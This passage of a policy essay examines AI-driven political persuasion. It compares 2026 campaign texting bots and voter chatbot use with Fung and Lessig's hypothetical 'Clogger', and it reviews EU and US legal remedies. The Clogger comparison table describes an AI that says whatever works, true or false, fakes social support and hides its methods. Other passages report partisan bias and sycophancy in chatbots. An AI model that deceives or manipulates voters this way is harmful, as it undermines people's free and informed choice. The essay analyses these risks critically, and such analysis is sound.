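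Nobody has a full list of the users, partly because vendors say their clients prefer not to be named. Experts told Javaid that Republicans were taking up AI faster, but Democrats used it too. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia. Parsi is "personally pretty against AI" and wanted to restrict new data centres, yet his campaign used chatbots to text voters because it wanted them to feel listened to. His case is a mild example of the pressure to use AI that Fung and Lessig predicted.

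Vendors mostly sell this service as a way to listen to voters. CBS News reports that the chatbots record what people care about and only sometimes try to change their minds. Convos gives campaigns reports on voters' most common questions and frustrations, according to KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates*. This information could matter more than the persuasion. If a campaign learns from 10,000 conversations that undecided voters are worried about hospital closures, it can talk about hospitals in an advertisement that millions of people see.

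The direct effect looks small. Vector Political, another vendor, told Javaid that by July it had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every hundred texts. If each conversation had a 5-point effect, the conversations would have produced 1,000 to 1,500 votes, spread across all of the firm's clients. Vector also said that 5% to 10% of people respond, which is hard to reconcile with those totals. It may have texted the same people several times, or may not count one-word replies as conversations.

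The best-documented case is the April 2026 Wisconsin Supreme Court election. Defend Our Courts, a group supporting the liberal candidate Chris Taylor, used Convos to text voters it had identified as undecided. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) reports the group's figures, which show that more than 1.1 million people received texts and over 10,000 responded. That response rate, about 1%, is close to the rate for the Meta invitation. If each conversation raised the chance of a vote for Taylor by 5 percentage points, 10,000 conversations would yield 500 votes, too few to decide a race that Taylor won easily.

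All of these figures come from organisations with an interest in the technology, and they count replies, not changed votes. The 5 points come from surveys and could be too high or too low. People who answer a campaign's text may be unusually open to persuasion, or they may already be supporters, in which case the conversation could at most help get them to the polls. A texting firm could measure its effect on turnout fairly easily by not texting a random part of its list and then checking the public records of who voted.

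The reply rate may also fall if every campaign buys a texting machine, because they will all be texting the same voters. Stefanie Party, a voter in Cleveland who gets up to five political texts a day, told Javaid that they make her "super, super annoyed". Jessica Alter, whose organisation Tech for Campaigns helps Democrats with digital marketing, said that political texting worked until campaigns overused it, and that AI is not best used to "rescue channels that people already hate".

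### Voters who ask a chatbot themselves

Some voters start the conversation themselves, so nobody has to pay to reach them. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes how Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, spent hours going through his midterm ballot with ChatGPT. It offered to compare candidates by criteria he chose, but said it shouldn't try to manipulate his views or tell him how to vote. No campaign controlled this conversation, though a campaign could hardly expect to get that much of a voter's attention.

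Campaigns do try to influence such answers indirectly. Campaigns & Elections' *Political Tech* page, which serves people who run campaigns, lists an article called "Five Ways Campaigns Can Win AI Search". Chatbots rely on the information they can find, so publishing more may help a candidate. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that current tools probably favour more vocal candidates. In Johnson's conversation, for example, ChatGPT gave plenty of information about the immigration record of his Republican senator, Shelley Moore Capito, and much less about her Democratic challenger, Rachel Fetty Anderson, who had published fewer details.

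The answers aren't always as careful as the ones Johnson got. Just before election day, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were getting facts about voting wrong and recommending candidates. States United's *Intelligence Gaps* found that they were slow to pick up changes in information about candidates. But Velez said the tools were becoming more accurate, though a year earlier he would have told voters to use an internet search instead. Few voters would spend hours researching a county race on their own.

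Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR he worries that a chatbot that tends to agree with its users will pick out facts that support the way a voter already leans, leaving the voter "more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world". That would harden people's choices more than it would change them. A chatbot that favoured one side would be a bigger danger. If five million voters consulted it and it moved them by one point on average, it would shift 50,000 votes, many times more than the texting programmes could plausibly have won. There is some evidence of such bias. In *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), Yujin Potter and colleagues found that the language models they tested, which are now old, favoured the Democratic presidential nominee, and that voters who talked to the models shifted in the same direction. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute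 of Technology who are studying how chatbots answer voters told Hsu, in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, that it was too early for firm conclusions about systematic bias, but that voters shouldn't treat AI as neutral.

Here the power would belong to AI companies. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that these companies could tilt a contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if both campaigns had equal access to the models. Fung and Lessig's essay doesn't cover the case where both sides' voters consult the same machine.

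### How close the actual tools come to Clogger

AI texting in 2026 resembled Clogger in holding individual conversations with large numbers of voters. It lacked most of the features that made Clogger alarming:

| Clogger | AI texting in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Writes every message to every voter | A person usually writes the first text, and the AI writes only to those who reply |
| Chooses which voters to approach | The campaign chooses, as Defend Our Courts did with undecided voters |
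| Talks to each voter for months | Voters can text back at any time, but Vector says only 10–20% of those who respond exchange ten or more texts |
| Trains itself on what wins votes | Convos reports voters' common concerns to the campaign |
| Says whatever works, true or false | Vendors tell the AI to use material the campaign has approved |
| Buries opposing messages and fakes the support of friends | The AI answers texts |
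| Hides its methods | The Wisconsin texts openly came from a "virtual assistant", though many campaigns keep their use of AI quiet |

A campaign could reverse several of these differences, for example by letting the AI write the first text or dropping the rule about approved material. But campaigns have selfish reasons to keep that rule. Nathan Rifkin, whose company Scale to Win runs outreach for progressive groups, warned Javaid that people can get chatbots to say "some pretty horrific things", which is worse when the chatbot is speaking as the candidate. Even a machine built only to win would have to avoid embarrassing its client. The other obstacle is that about 99 in every 100 texts didn't lead to a conversation, which a campaign can't change just by deciding to.

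## The proposed remedies and what became of them

Fung and Lessig considered four ways to keep Clogger out of elections. Campaigns could agree not to use it, privacy rules could deny it personal data, election authorities could ban or restrict it, and the law could require it to identify itself. Fung and Lessig expected an agreement among campaigns to fail. Lawmakers have since tried versions of the other three and gone furthest in the European Union, where free-speech law restricts them less than in the United States.

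### Voluntary restraint

The essay quickly rejects voluntary restraint because campaigns are under competitive pressure. Restraint could still work if voters punished campaigns for misusing AI. Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, tested this in June 2024 on 4,451 Republicans, Democrats and independents. Some were told that the Democrats had used AI deceptively, some were told that the Republicans had, and a control group was told neither. People strongly disapproved of AI deception, but the party responsible lost no significant favourability among its supporters or its opponents. Learning about the deception did increase support for strict regulation, including a ban on all AI development. Voters who object to Clogger might therefore call for a law without changing their vote. However, a real scandal with weeks of news coverage could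 do a party more damage than a short description in a survey.

The companies that make the models could also refuse to serve campaigns. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibited political campaigning and lobbying. Anthropic had a similarly broad rule until September 2025, when it narrowed the ban to uses that deceive people, disrupt democratic processes or target voters. The models don't reliably enforce such rules themselves. In one of the 2026 persuasion trials, they never refused to persuade. A company can close a campaign's account, but first it has to notice what the campaign is doing. It has no such control over open models, which campaigns can run on their own computers. The British trials showed that campaigns can make these models about as persuasive as GPT-4o.

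### Privacy

Fung and Lessig argue that every piece of personal data Clogger can't get makes it less effective, because it would use that data to choose voters, write to them and follow them through the campaign. The European Union's Regulation 2024/900 on political advertising comes close to what they wanted. According to the European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*, the regulation has applied in full since 10 October 2025.

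Under the regulation, a campaign may use personal data to target online political advertisements only if it collected the data from the person concerned, so it cannot buy them from a broker. That person must also have explicitly consented to this particular use. Even with consent, the campaign may not profile people using sensitive data, which includes political opinions, religion and ethnic origin. Anyone who refuses consent must still be able to use the website or app without political advertising. Parties may write to their own members and subscribers under looser rules, provided they do not use personal data to select who gets which message.

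These conditions would stop Clogger from studying a voter's browsing history without asking. They would restrict a chatbot less, because a voter who tells it about a long commute has supplied the data directly. But the campaign would still need consent to use that information for targeting, and it couldn't profile the voter by political opinions, which are most of what people tell a campaign chatbot.

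The main objection to privacy rules is that personalisation added little to persuasion in the experiments. Data matter more for finding people to talk to. Defend Our Courts needed phone numbers and a list of undecided voters before its chatbot could text anyone in Wisconsin. Since reaching voters is the hardest part of Clogger's job, privacy rules could hinder it considerably even if they barely changed its messages.

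The obligations in the European regulation also led Meta and Google, which dominate online advertising in Europe, to stop carrying political advertisements in the EU (University of Technology Sydney, 2026). One of the first national votes after that was Hungary's election in April 2026, which ended Viktor Orbán's 16 years in power. The civil liberties organisation Liberties monitored the campaign and found that online attempts to influence voters had not decreased but had moved to undeclared advertisements, proxy pages and paid influencers.

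EDMO's *The Houdini Ads* describes how unevenly Meta enforced its own ban in Hungary. Meta eventually classified as political only 21 of 30 almost identical versions of one video. A group called NEM promoted six versions of an AI-made smear video, and all six ran to the end of their campaign. Tech Policy Press' *EU Political Ad Rules Leave Elections Open to Foreign Manipulation* describes similar gaps in Cyprus, where anonymous campaigns spread false claims about opinion polls just before voting day. Clogger could exploit the same gaps, and researchers would find its messages harder to trace than ads in an official archive.

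### Europe's rules for election AI

The EU was still negotiating its AI Act when the essay appeared, and Fung and Lessig welcomed a draft that classed AI for influencing voters as "high risk". The final law keeps this category, which covers AI systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote. The European Commission's *Recital 62* cites the risks of undue external interference with the right to vote and of harm to democracy and the rule of law. The category excludes systems whose output voters never encounter directly, such as software for organising campaign staff.

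A company could sell a high-risk system like Clogger in the EU after assessing its risks, but would have to document how it works, keep logs and let people oversee it. Good logs would help with the accountability problem, because investigators could use them to reconstruct some of what Clogger had done.

The Commission published draft guidelines on when AI systems are high-risk on 19 May 2026. They are not binding but will probably become a benchmark for regulators, according to Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk Under the AI Act* (2026). European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* explains that the guidelines set two conditions: somebody must intend the system to influence elections, and people must be directly exposed to its output. Regulators do not have to show that the system changes any votes, which matters for Clogger because its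 effect on votes might be too small to measure.

Clogger would almost certainly be high-risk under the European Commission's examples, which include chatbots that political actors use to win voters' support for a candidate and AI that targets political advertisements. Tools that only draft slogans and messages for a party to review and deliver are exempt. This exemption is sensible for a tool that helps speechwriters, but campaigns might also use it to get around the law. A campaign could have an AI write 100,000 different messages and ask a volunteer to approve them in batches without reading them. The messages would reach voters much as Clogger's would, although the AI could not converse with voters live.

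The European Partnership for Democracy identifies two more gaps in the draft guidelines. They do not settle whether software that analyses voters is high-risk when its results are used for targeting. They also suggest that a general-purpose chatbot can fall under the rules if nothing stops it from advising people how to vote, but they do not state clearly when this applies. Protection is therefore less certain for voters who ask ChatGPT about their ballots than for voters who get texts from a campaign's bot. The Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026.

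The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them for election systems until 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. Most or all of the elections due in France, Spain, Italy and Poland in 2027 will take place before that date. A system already on the market by then will be exempt until its design changes significantly, and a court may have to decide whether a machine's continual retraining of itself counts as such a change.

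Another part of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI that uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. This seems to describe Clogger at its worst, but a regulator would have to show that the technique impaired people's ability to decide and that a changed vote is a significant harm. Either would be hard to prove if the message consisted mostly of facts about hospitals.

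### Replicant speech and the First Amendment

For the United States, Fung and Lessig suggested that election commissions ban or severely regulate such machines. The First Amendment is an obstacle because it protects political speech more strongly than almost any other kind. Lessig answers that replicant speech has no automatic claim to this protection. Nobody in the campaign chooses Clogger's words the way a candidate chooses the words of a leaflet she types, and perhaps nobody there reads them. The essay accepts that the nation might decide to give machines rights, but argues that it should do so deliberately rather than by assuming that James Madison's views in 1789 were meant to cover AI.

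Defenders of AI speech can reply that a person is speaking, because a campaign buys Clogger, gives it a goal and pays for its messages, much as a company speaks through an advertising agency whose work its directors never see. They can also appeal to the audience's rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that barred the post office from delivering foreign communist propaganda unless the addressee asked for it. The ruling protected the First Amendment rights of the people who wanted to read the material, even though the foreign governments that sent it had none to assert. On this view, the First Amendment protects Clogger's messages because voters have a right to receive them, whether or not Clogger has rights of its own.

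Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, considered both arguments in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the maker of a companion chatbot after her 14-year-old son killed himself. The company replied that people have a constitutional right to hear speech, whoever or whatever produced it, according to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*. Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) reports that Conway refused to dismiss the case on those grounds on 21 May 2025. She wrote that the defendants "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech" (quoted by Courthouse News).

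The ruling supports Lessig less than that sentence suggests. Conway was "not prepared" to call the output speech "at this stage", which left the question open, and she let the company assert its users' right to receive what the chatbot wrote, according to the Free Speech Center. The parties then settled, so no higher court reviewed the decision. The free-speech group FIRE argues that Conway broke with an established tradition of applying the First Amendment to new technology. A campaign would also have a stronger First Amendment claim than a companion app, because it would be discussing an election on behalf of a named candidate.

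The US District Court for the Eastern District of California treated AI content as ordinary human speech when it held, in its *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025), that a California law on election deepfakes violated the First Amendment. The law, AB 2839, prohibited deceptive audio and video likely to harm a candidate's prospects, and allowed anyone who received such material to sue. Christopher Kohls, who had used an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice in a parody video, challenged AB 2839 and another state law on election deepfakes within minutes of the governor signing them, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024).

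Judge John Mendez agreed that California had a compelling interest in honest elections, but found that the state had not chosen the least restrictive way to protect them. It could have limited the law to false statements about when, where and how to vote, let only candidates who had actually been harmed sue, or relied on fact-checking and other people's replies. The same month, Mendez struck down the companion law, AB 2655, which would have made platforms remove deepfakes that users reported (Bloomberg Government, *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*, 2025). California appealed in September 2025. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents Kohls, lists briefs in the appeal up to March 2026.

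The replicant argument didn't arise in this case because people had made and published the videos. But a law against Clogger would face a similar test if a court attributed its messages to the campaign, since it would also single out speech about elections. Fung and Lessig could then make an argument that wasn't available to California. Mendez relied on answering false speech with more speech, which works for a public video that millions of people can see and criticise, but an opponent can't answer a private message without knowing that it exists.

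Rules that cover a technology regardless of its use might survive more easily. In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), political consultants challenged the federal restrictions on automated calls to mobile phones. The Supreme Court struck down an exception for calls collecting government debt but left the restrictions in force, including for political calls. A rule requiring consent before a machine starts any text conversation, commercial or political, would probably have a better chance of surviving than a ban on election chatbots.

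### Disclosure

Fung and Lessig considered disclosure constitutionally safer, though a smaller step. Their milder sample disclaimer reads "This AI-generated ad was paid for by the Sam Jones for Congress Committee", which adds only "AI-generated" to a notice American voters already know. The stronger one would also explain why Clogger sent the message, giving the predicted gain of 0.0002%, but voters could make little use of that number.

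Even a short disclaimer carries some legal risk. AB 2839 allowed parody if it carried a label, but in many videos the label would have filled the screen, and Mendez wrote that it "would kill the joke". Mendez also held that laws requiring factual disclosures in non-commercial speech must pass the strictest test. Other courts have been more lenient about notices of who paid for an advertisement, and a short disclaimer is far more like those notices than like AB 2839's parody label.

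Some places already require campaign bots to identify themselves. Javaid reports that campaigns in California and North Dakota must tell people in the first message if they are talking to a virtual assistant, and that New Jersey may soon require campaigns to disclose their use of generative AI to provide election information. But California's bot law, as passed in 2018, only prohibits using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them and influence their vote, so a prosecutor would have to prove intent. The EU's AI Act requires chatbots to tell people that they are talking to an AI unless this is obvious, a duty that has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Cobalt.

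Elsewhere, campaigns can often choose whether to disclose their use of AI. Convos encourages its clients to disclose it in their first text, according to Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*. Its co-founder Andrew Missey said some people reply more readily and talk for longer when they know they are texting with an AI. This is a vendor's impression, not a measurement, but the experiments also give little reason to think a label would protect voters from persuasion.

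Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. They showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some saw a label saying an AI wrote the message, some saw a label saying a human expert wrote it, and the rest saw no label. The messages moved opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference, even though nearly everyone who saw a label believed it. Chen and colleagues likewise found no difference in persuasion when their chatbot posed as a human.

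People may still resent the machine. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, studied this with 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the UK in February and March 2026. Each person named a political issue that mattered to them, then read about a campaign on the opposite side that wanted to talk about it. At random, the description said that either a human or an AI chatbot would do the talking, and that the aim was either to inform or to persuade. Participants then answered questions on seven-point scales. The table shows how far each change moved the average answer:

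| Answer | AI instead of a human (US / UK) | Persuading instead of informing (US / UK) |
|---|---|---|
| Willing to take part | +0.02 / −0.03 | −0.18 / −0.23 |
| The outreach is acceptable | −0.58 / −0.55 | −0.50 / −0.57 |
| It threatens my freedom to decide | +0.19 / +0.27 | +0.87 / +0.79 |
| It has a positive impact | −0.44 / −0.31 | −0.30 / −0.31 |
| I would avoid future campaign contact | +0.38 / +0.50 | +0.42 / +0.56 |
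| Negative view of the organisation | +0.55 / +0.48 | +0.38 / +0.40 |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the two for AI in the first row and the American −0.18. People thought worse of a campaign that used AI but were no less willing to talk to it, so a campaign that tracked only its reply rate would not notice the damage.

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch had expected an AI that openly tried to persuade to provoke an especially bad reaction. It got the worst ratings overall, but the penalty for being an AI and the penalty for trying to persuade did not reinforce each other, and in the UK they partly overlapped. People also penalized an AI that only informed them, which is a problem for vendors who present their chatbots as a way of listening to voters.

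The half-point penalty for the organisation seems to conflict with the 2024 experiment, in which parties lost no significant favourability. This may be because the earlier experiment named the Democrats and Republicans, about whom most Americans already have firm opinions, while the later one described an unnamed campaign. The 2026 participants also only imagined the conversation, always with a campaign they disagreed with. The study therefore did not test how people judge an AI from their own side, though Clogger might gain most by getting its own supporters to vote.

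Disclosure therefore mostly fails if its purpose is to weaken the message. But Fung and Lessig's main reason was that voters deserve to know when a bot is speaking to them, and a label can serve that purpose without changing anyone's mind. A voter who knows that a machine wrote the message, checks its claims and finds them convincing has been treated fairly. Disclosure should also work better against Clogger's stranger tactics than against its arguments. Flooding a voter with sports news works only while the voter doesn't know who is sending it, so a notice that the Sam Jones committee had paid for the hockey scores would expose the tactic.

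Fung and Lessig also thought voters should know why the bot is speaking to them. When a campaign uses personal data to target an online political advertisement, the EU's advertising regulation requires it to explain which groups it targeted, what kinds of data it used and whether an AI did the targeting. Journalists, researchers and rival parties can ask for the same details free of charge. A rival could therefore learn which groups Clogger was targeting, but not what it had told voters in private conversations.
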